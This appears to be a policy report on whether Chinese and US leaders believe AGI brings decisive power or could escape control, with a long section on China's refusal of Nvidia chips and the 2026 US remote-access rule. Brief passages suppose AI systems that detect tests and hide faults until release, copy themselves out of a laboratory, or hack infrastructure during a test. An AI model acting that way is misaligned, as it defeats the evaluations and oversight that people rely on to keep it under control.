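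Johnson (2025) takes the opposite view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. He argues that the Communist Party treats diffusion and frontier research as two parts of one strategy, in which diffusion brings growth and legitimacy now and breakthroughs bring capabilities that foreigners cannot withhold. If he is right, evidence that China wants AI in its factories does not show whether it also wants AGI.

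Johnson's evidence comes from both national leaders and local governments. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's leading body, that AI was a strategic lever for winning the global competition in science and technology, and he urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. In 2020 the city of Beijing and central ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", and in April 2025 Shanghai began a programme that divided the field into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. That month Xi told the Politburo, in Johnson's translation, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

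Xi's Chinese phrase contains no word for "decisive", a word that would have mattered if he had used it. The phrase means roughly to get in early and gain an edge, which a leader could also say about electric cars. Johnson himself later translates it as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage".

Some of the provincial evidence is also weaker than it looks. Inner Mongolia's contest in "general artificial intelligence" attracted more than 120 companies and Anhui's attracted more than 300 teams, but both were contests in applying the technology, and Anhui offered subsidies to winning projects that settled in the province. This looks more like industrial policy for general-purpose AI than an attempt to build a machine that matches human beings. Johnson also infers from passages about AI agents and large models that the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 "effectively designated applied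 AGI" as a benchmark for modernisation.

Alibaba has been much more explicit. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Johnson treats the remark as a sign of what the Party-state now thinks. The remark is better evidence about Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and benefits when customers expect AI to keep growing. Still, a company that depends on the Party's goodwill would be unlikely to announce a goal it expected the leadership to oppose.

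The strongest official evidence came in March 2026, in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's priorities to 2030. In it, the government pledged to encourage work on AI agents, embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other body) and related fields, and to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence is about "general-purpose large models". Qian points out that Beijing now distinguishes the two ideas, so *tongyong rengong zhineng* can no longer be read in its old, harmless sense of "general-purpose AI".

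But "exploring" is a weak commitment, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Poe Zhao, an analyst whom Qian cites, finds that the government's 2026 AI agenda still puts concrete deployment targets ahead of general ambitions. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits both the new wording and its lack of prominence in the plan.

### A different idea of AGI

The dominant theory in the leading American laboratories is that AGI will come through recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI writes the code and does the research for its successor, with compute as the critical input. Chinese scientists who want AGI often expect it to arrive by another route.

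Many Chinese researchers think an AI system must also learn from the physical world. Qian describes their version of the loop in three steps. Developers first build a model that handles images and sound as well as text, with a "world model" that predicts the physical consequences of an action. They then put it in a robot. Finally, they train the model on the results of the robot's actions, and the improved model acts again. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a pioneer of the field, places interaction with the physical world last, after conversation with people and practice by agents in virtual environments. This loop runs far more slowly than one made of software, because a robot needs time to carry out each physical action.

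Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds that AGI must perceive and act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session on AI. A leader who accepts this theory has less reason to fear that an American lead in chips will soon become permanent, and can count Chinese factories and robots as an advantage in AI. That makes a crash programme less urgent. The theory may be partly a product of China's shortage of compute, as Qian suggests, just as the American theory suits a country with plenty of chips. In that case, Chinese belief in it could fade if the shortage ended.

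Chinese developers are meanwhile doing much of the same work as American laboratories but describing it in different terms. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", so analysts who search Chinese documents for it will miss such work. But the work doesn't prove that Xi is racing to build AGI, since automated coding pays for itself whether or not a developer believes in AGI.

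There is good evidence that China's leaders regard AI as one of the main sources of national power, but little evidence that they expect the first superintelligence to decide the contest between states. A secret programme could exist, and the Five-Year Plan shows that official interest is growing. Most likely, Beijing wants to be able to pursue AGI if it proves feasible and has not yet based its strategy on getting there first.

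### What "controllable" means in Chinese

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Taken literally, his statement is about loss of control, and he made it to the foreign leader whose cooperation would matter most.

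In Chinese politics, though, "controllable" also has other meanings. Xi's April 2025 call for "autonomous and controllable" AI hardware and software referred to technology that foreigners can't cut off. Johnson expects the Party's concern for internal security to shape what "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI means in practice. A chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects would then fall short of the standard even if it posed no threat to humanity.

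State media have not made the meaning much clearer. After the September summit, China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) said that people must control AI and that AI must serve them. It listed the risks as disinformation, leaks of personal data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse. These all treat AI as a tool or a flawed product, and none requires a system that resists correction.

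DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 where several of China's expert advisers rejected American calls to slow down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said development comes first. He would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and mandatory incident reporting have not stopped progress. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, said recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry.

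Gao's exception describes the same systems that worry people who fear loss of control, so he can't think the idea absurd. He disagrees with them about the remedy because he assumes regulators can identify the dangerous systems and leave the rest alone. That would be a good policy if tests were reliable, but if a model can detect a test, its faults may appear only after release. The aviation comparison has a similar weakness, because investigators have learned from many crashes, but if people lost control of a superintelligence, there might be no one left to investigate.

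These men advise the government but do not speak for it. Their remarks, together with Xi's, make it fairly likely that people near the top think loss of control is possible. There is much less evidence that any of them would give up growth or capability to prevent it.

### Whoever wins, wins

American officials often talk about an AI race, and some have proposed making it a state project. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project-style programme. This is the clearest official endorsement of the belief that AGI brings decisive power, but the commission can only advise.

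*Winning the Race*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. A country builds an ecosystem by getting many people to buy and use its technology, so this goal is closer to Ding's idea of diffusion than to Aschenbrenner's superintelligence.

Trump put it more starkly after returning from Shenzhen in November. He told reporters that the United States was first in AI, China was second and nobody else was close, then added, "But whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump uses "SI" for all AI and is seldom precise, so it is unclear whether he meant that superintelligence decides the fate of nations or that AI is the industry to lead.

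Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a more concrete reason to stay ahead: Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence. His argument supports keeping a lead while attackers and defenders both improve, and it doesn't depend on a final victory. The Pentagon's plans are also compatible with several beliefs about AI. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, which would make sense even if AI stopped improving.

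The Trump administration has tightened some chip controls while licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A government convinced that compute would soon decide who dominates the world would probably not sell any to its rival. Trump and his senior officials therefore seem to believe that leadership in AI brings very large economic and military gains, but it is much less certain that they expect it to bring the power to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. That expectation is easier to find in the AI laboratories, and Qian traces Washington's talk of a race partly to the laboratories' theory that whoever starts recursive self-improvement first will win.

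### Warnings that Washington has heard

The same laboratories have told the government that the technology is dangerous. In September Amodei asked for frontier AI development to slow down, and on 30 November he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published essays urging more caution. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. In the same essay, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

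In Hong Kong, Gong objected that science and the market should set the pace of AI, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. The warning is fair, because a leading company might gain from rules that its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, and describing AI as enormously dangerous also promotes it as enormously powerful. But slower frontier development would cost these companies revenue too, and critics can check their claims about danger against incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

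Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks the main thing is not to lose the lead to China, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At the Shenzhen summit he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said "we have to watch it". He told Fox News afterwards that he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

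Trump's administration has taken some small steps that fit a mild concern. The Action Plan called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, because even developers don't know well how frontier models work inside. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A government that thought a company might soon lose control of a superintelligence would want the power to stop that company.

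Some members of Congress hold much stronger opinions. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, shared Wang's essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such demands could become policy after an election or an accident, but they don't reflect the current government's view. Trump's own position is unusually clear, because he has repeatedly said he won't slow the AI companies down, despite public warnings from their heads. He may privately think that the danger is real but the Chinese threat is worse, in which case he would make the same choices.

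### The dialogue between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com quotes both announcements, which are otherwise nearly the same.

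In a speech on 10 November about the channel's purpose, Bessent said he expected the two sides to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, and to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) carried the speech. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

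How useful the channel would be depends on these details. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a faulty test, a quick call could keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But the caller would have to admit a failure to a rival, perhaps before knowing its cause, and the person who answered would need the authority to hold back a response.

The two presidents also discussed military AI at Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version covers every decision but the second covers only the largest, so a drone that chose its own target might violate only the first. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military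 AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Even a clear rule of this kind would address a narrower danger than loss of control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Having a human approve each strike might prevent some of these mistakes, but it would do nothing about a system that copied itself out of a laboratory.

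The two governments set 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Agreement on that would be better evidence of shared concern than anything so far, because companies in both countries would have to spend time and money to comply. An incident channel is weaker evidence because it costs almost nothing, and two governments might want one even if both were racing.

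### Placing the two governments

| Government | AI will bring decisive power | AI could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| China | Probably not a basis for policy yet, though interest in AGI is growing (moderate confidence) | Leaders acknowledge the danger in general terms (moderate confidence), but how seriously they take it is unclear |
| United States | Leaders believe that leading AI is vital (high confidence), but may not expect it to bring lasting dominance (low confidence) | Leaders concede some danger (moderate confidence) but reject it as a reason to slow down (high confidence) |

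The judgements about China are less certain because its leaders say less in public and punish officials who contradict them. Those about the United States could go out of date sooner because they depend heavily on one president.

Washington is closer than Beijing to the most dangerous combination of beliefs, which is being sure of AI's power and unworried about its safety. Beijing could adopt the same beliefs quickly, because it already believes that technology decides the rank of nations and it can watch what American models do. If its leaders concluded that software alone could produce superintelligence, they might set a deadline for AGI, pool the compute of several companies or put one official in charge of the effort. Any of these would be much stronger evidence of a race than another speech. The clearest sign that Washington had changed its view of the danger would be a legal power to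 halt training runs, used at least once against an American company that was ahead of its Chinese rivals.

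## China's refusal of Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026

Between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, China refused or delayed most of the AI chips that the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell it, even though Chinese companies had ordered about two million of one model alone. Whether the refusals and delays were restraint about AI depends on Beijing's reasons and on how much computing power Chinese companies obtained in other ways.

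### What China refused, and when

The first chip in dispute was the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just below the 2023 American export limits. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2025), Lennart Heim of RAND explains that it had about a seventh of the processing power of Nvidia's H100 but more memory bandwidth, which made it much better for inference than for training. Chinese buyers had acquired about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The Trump administration banned the chip that month, then allowed sales again in the summer in return for a 15% fee.

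In July 2025 China's internet regulator said Nvidia's H20 might contain back doors for remote access, tracking or switching the chip off, which Nvidia denied. In September the regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip made for China, as they were about to order tens of thousands. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) describes both steps. Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China* reports that officials discouraged the largest technology companies from using the H20 that autumn, and in some cases forbade it.

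In December 2025 President Trump offered to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, with the American government taking 25% of each sale. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and ByteDance and Alibaba immediately asked Nvidia about large orders, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February, but the company still needed Beijing's approval.

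In the first week of January 2026, Chinese officials told companies to stop buying Nvidia's H200s for the time being. A week later they said they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research laboratories. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) notes that companies were to buy the chips only when "necessary", a word that officials left undefined and could later interpret more loosely. Chinese companies had ordered about two million H200s for 2026, worth $54 billion, but Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, so most buyers would have had to wait even with Beijing's approval.

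In May 2026 China banned imports of some Nvidia chips, including the RTX 5090D V2, a graphics card made for the Chinese market. Semafor noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just joined Trump's visit to Beijing at the last minute. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number of H200s delivered to China was "trivial". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his department had by then approved about ten Chinese buyers.

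Beijing relaxed its rule slightly that month, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. By early November several companies had received about 10,000 each. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow.

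### The reasons given and the reasons inferred

Chinese officials said very little in public. Asked about the H200 in December 2025, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that China favoured mutually beneficial cooperation. A spokesman asked whether Beijing had told companies to avoid the H20 said he was not aware of it. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* collects these answers and also cites people familiar with the discussions, who said in private that any purchase had to be a stopgap that didn't undermine self-sufficiency, that officials might tie each company's quota to its purchases of Chinese chips, and that they would pass on the decision informally instead of announcing it.

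Self-reliance is the best-supported explanation. It accounts for the proposed quotas and for a plan to spend about two trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80% of technology such as AI chips (Lenta.ru, *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). It also fits how Chinese officials usually think about technological risk. A study of government texts from 2005 to 2022, described in Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology*, found that officials began to pay real attention to such risk at two moments, both when they learned what the United States could do to them.

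Security concerns explain part of the policy. In January Bloomberg reported a plan to let private companies buy H200s for commercial use while barring the armed forces, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. A government worried about back doors would make roughly this distinction, but that worry doesn't explain why Beijing then restricted private companies too.

The evidence that China was bargaining is weaker. Some observers saw the January limits as leverage ahead of a visit by Trump, and a Chinese chip analyst predicted that approval would depend on whether relations improved. Relations improved enough for Xi to visit Washington in September, yet in early November the chips were still in Hong Kong. Beijing may have been holding out for more, but it had passed up an obvious chance to exchange approval of the chips for concessions.

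Chinese commentators disagreed about whether China should buy Nvidia's chips. Hu Xijin, a well-known media figure, called the American offer a scheme to keep China dependent and weaken its will to make its own. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, argued that Washington could approve sales one day and ban them the next, that the chips might be used to spy on China, and that some Chinese computing centres already stood partly idle. Cloud operators disagreed about the need for Nvidia's chips. One told the magazine Caixin that Chinese chips were only about as good as the H20, and another said that the country was short of compute for training. A semiconductor consultant estimated that cloud companies needed at least four million GPUs, enough to leave Chinese chipmakers plenty of room to grow even with H200 imports.

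In April, the consultancy Trivium China (2026) more bluntly called the refusal a "huge mistake" that protected chipmakers at the expense of their only customers, the AI companies. It reported that the state newspaper Global Times had given another reason for not buying: Nvidia wanted full payment in advance, with no refunds, even though American policy might change before delivery.

No Chinese official appears to have cited the danger of advanced AI as a reason for any of these decisions, either in public or in the private instructions that reporters have described. Hu, Xiang and the people in the industry did not mention it either. The policy's design is also evidence against it as a hidden motive. In July officials told companies to use their H200s for training models and Chinese chips for inference. A government afraid of what a frontier model might do would have allowed foreign chips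 for inference but not for training.

### How much compute China has, and from where

China's refusal of H200s would have limited its frontier AI much more if its companies had had no other supply. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. An H200 counts as one H100 on this measure and an H20 as about 0.15. In April 2026 ChinaTalk counted chips by source:

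| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million. Two million H200s would have raised it by about 70%, so the refusal was large. But Chinese companies had already obtained about as much compute by smuggling as by legal purchase, and more than twice as much by renting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 through 2025. These figures are rough, and ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single smuggling case.

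Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A disclosure by the US House of Representatives in November 2026 revealed that the two companies had also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. American officials returned the applications without a decision.

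*Reuters* (2026) examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company documents and found projects in China worth 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that involved restricted Nvidia processors. Some projects were operating and others were only planned, and the sum includes buildings and power supplies. Universities and companies backed by local governments were among the users, so at least some public bodies in China were still seeking Nvidia hardware.

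Estimates differ on how much China depends on rented chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that chips rented overseas make up nearly a quarter of China's supply, and smuggled chips another fifth. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put the rented share at about 30% in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. ChinaTalk gives two estimates, which are further apart than IFP's and Wang's.

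| Estimate (2026) | Share rented abroad | Amount rented | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April | 36% | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| IFP, October | 22% | 1.0 million | 4.6 million |
| Hutong, November | About 30% | Not given | Not given |
| ChinaTalk, November | About 20% | At least 1.2 million | About 6 million or more |

We inferred the last total from ChinaTalk's share and amount, and IFP's comes from a report by the Russian site ServerNews. The estimates of rented compute are similar. They differ mainly on how much other compute China has, which depends on smuggling, domestic output and how fast both grew during 2026. Wang may have left out some chips that IFP includes. If IFP dropped smuggled chips from its total, its overseas share would rise from 22% to about 27%, close to hers.

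The rented share rises from a fifth to a third when ChinaTalk counts only compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese ones. The higher figure is more useful for assessing frontier AI, and the lower one for assessing AI use across the economy.

Beijing wants to rely on domestic chips, but they are still scarce. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker, has begun producing a type of memory that Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is running at 98% of capacity. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors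 in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, but a high share would not make up for a small total supply.

### The American rules of November 2026

The US Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. ChinaTalk equates this limit to roughly 760 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), officials will add up the computing power of data centres that share work, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a job among several sites.

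The rule also covers chips already in place. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, wherever the customer is based. American buyers are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments.

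The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company might rent in Virginia instead of Malaysia. It also exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks a user's next video. One operator in Malaysia gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, which runs such a system, and a generous reading of the exemption could let a lot of compute through. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by more than five months. Models might be delayed by less, because Chinese developers can still learn from American ones.

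American lawyers had thought such renting was legal. The Commerce Department had once advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its rules have prohibited this kind of rental since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. Whichever reading is correct, the dispute strongly supports any Chinese official who had warned against relying on American permission.

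The first effects appeared within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the next day that the company might cut its long-term target for data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a site in Malaysia that would serve ByteDance. Oracle had cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent early in the month, after American officials raised concerns.

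These three companies have income from other businesses and are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Smaller laboratories such as Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek are more exposed. They lose money, depend on new models to attract investors, and may have to rent chips from their larger rivals. They cannot quickly switch to Chinese chips, since DeepSeek and others face waits of more than a year for the latest ones.

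Another part of the November rule tightened checks on factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers, and TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to Chinese customers. Nvidia has confirmed that it stopped sending H200s to China, even though it holds some American licences. On 30 November, Nvidia announced technology that tracks its chips' locations. Beijing's complaint of July 2025 now looks less far-fetched, although the announcement doesn't show that the H20 had a hidden tracker.

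From November, part of the limit on Chinese compute comes from the American rule rather than Beijing's choice. If Tencent's next model is late because it has lost its rented chips, the delay will not be evidence of whether Beijing is willing to hold back. Beijing still largely controls whether the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong enter the mainland. They equal about half of the rented compute that ChinaTalk counts as suitable for frontier training, so letting them in would replace much of what the American rule might remove. If Beijing does so, it will have shown that it accepted a shortage only while its companies could make up for it with rented chips.

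### Judging the refusal

China's refusal can be judged by what Beijing believed, what its evidence supported and what is true. Each judgment also depends on what AI turns out to be. This section first considers the possibility that superintelligence is near and dangerous, and then the possibility that AI is an ordinary technology whose benefits come from wide use.

| Standard | Superintelligence is near and dangerous | AI is an ordinary technology |
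|---|---|---|
| Beijing's beliefs | Defensible, but inconsistent | The same |
| The evidence | Right to refuse, but far too little | Right to limit imports, but too strict |
| The facts | Probably a small help | Depends on whether Chinese chips catch up |

In January 2026, China's leaders seem to have thought that AI mattered a great deal, that the United States would use any dependence against them, and that they had time to build an industry. The historian Chris Miller told ChinaTalk that SMIC was still using its scarce advanced production lines for smartphone chips, which a country racing to AGI would hardly do. Given these beliefs, it was reasonable to turn down a chip that Washington might soon ban again, whatever AI turns out to be.

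Refusing chips while letting companies rent them was less reasonable, since a cut-off hurts renters more than owners, unless Beijing really believed that Nvidia could disable the chips remotely. Beijing might answer that the companies arranged the rentals themselves and that renting kept American hardware out of China. The rentals were cut off in November.

If the evidence supported the view of AI as an ordinary technology, limiting imports could be a sensible way to give Chinese chipmakers customers. But by December 2025, people in the industry were already saying that Chinese chipmakers couldn't meet demand and that their capacity wouldn't grow much until about 2027. Huawei would have lost few sales in the meantime if China had imported more H200s. The main constraints on Chinese chipmaking are shortages of equipment and memory, which refusing Nvidia's chips does not relieve.

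By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, or over $110,000 a chip, while the chips ordered in January had averaged about $27,000 each. The server price includes other parts and a smuggler's profit, but the gap shows how badly companies wanted the chips. July's limited quota, with H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference, was a better policy than January's near-ban, and a larger quota would probably have been better still.

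If the evidence instead suggested that superintelligence is near and dangerous, China was right to refuse chips that would have gone into frontier training, but the refusal achieved little. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents suitable for such training. The chips in Hong Kong would add a sixth to that. If doubling a country's frontier compute moves it forward by three to seven months, as earlier estimates suggested, keeping those chips out delays China by about three to seven weeks. Refusing all two million chips ordered would delay it by roughly two to four and a half months.

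A few months could be worth having if someone used them for safety work. But Beijing asked the United States for nothing in exchange, and its silence gave Washington no reason to think it was holding back. A government that took the danger seriously would have limited training on all chips, whether domestic, rented or imported, and offered inspections in return for similar American limits. Beijing should have let in more chips if AI is ordinary, or closed the other routes to frontier training too if it is dangerous.

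It is too early to judge the refusal by its results. If superintelligence comes soon and proves dangerous, the refusal will have helped slightly, partly because 600,000 finished chips sat in storage instead of going to another developer. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology and Chinese chips are plentiful by 2028, Beijing will look wise, though American controls were already pushing it to develop its own chips.

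The refusal is still not good evidence of restraint. A government that wants less frontier AI has to limit the country's total computing power, and China's was growing quickly. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur that it would almost double within the year. Inspur sells to this market and IDC studies it for companies that do, which could bias the forecast, but the building programme and the orders for three million weaker cards also suggest rapid growth.

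In the earlier example, a rival raised its estimate that a state was being cautious from 20% to 27% after the state refused foreign chips. Suppose the rival then learns that the state's largest companies have applied for a million of the same chips for data centres abroad. If a cautious government would allow that 10% of the time and any other government 60%, the estimate falls to about 6%. An American official who knew about the applications in Southeast Asia would have had good reason to think that China objected to the supplier but still wanted the compute.
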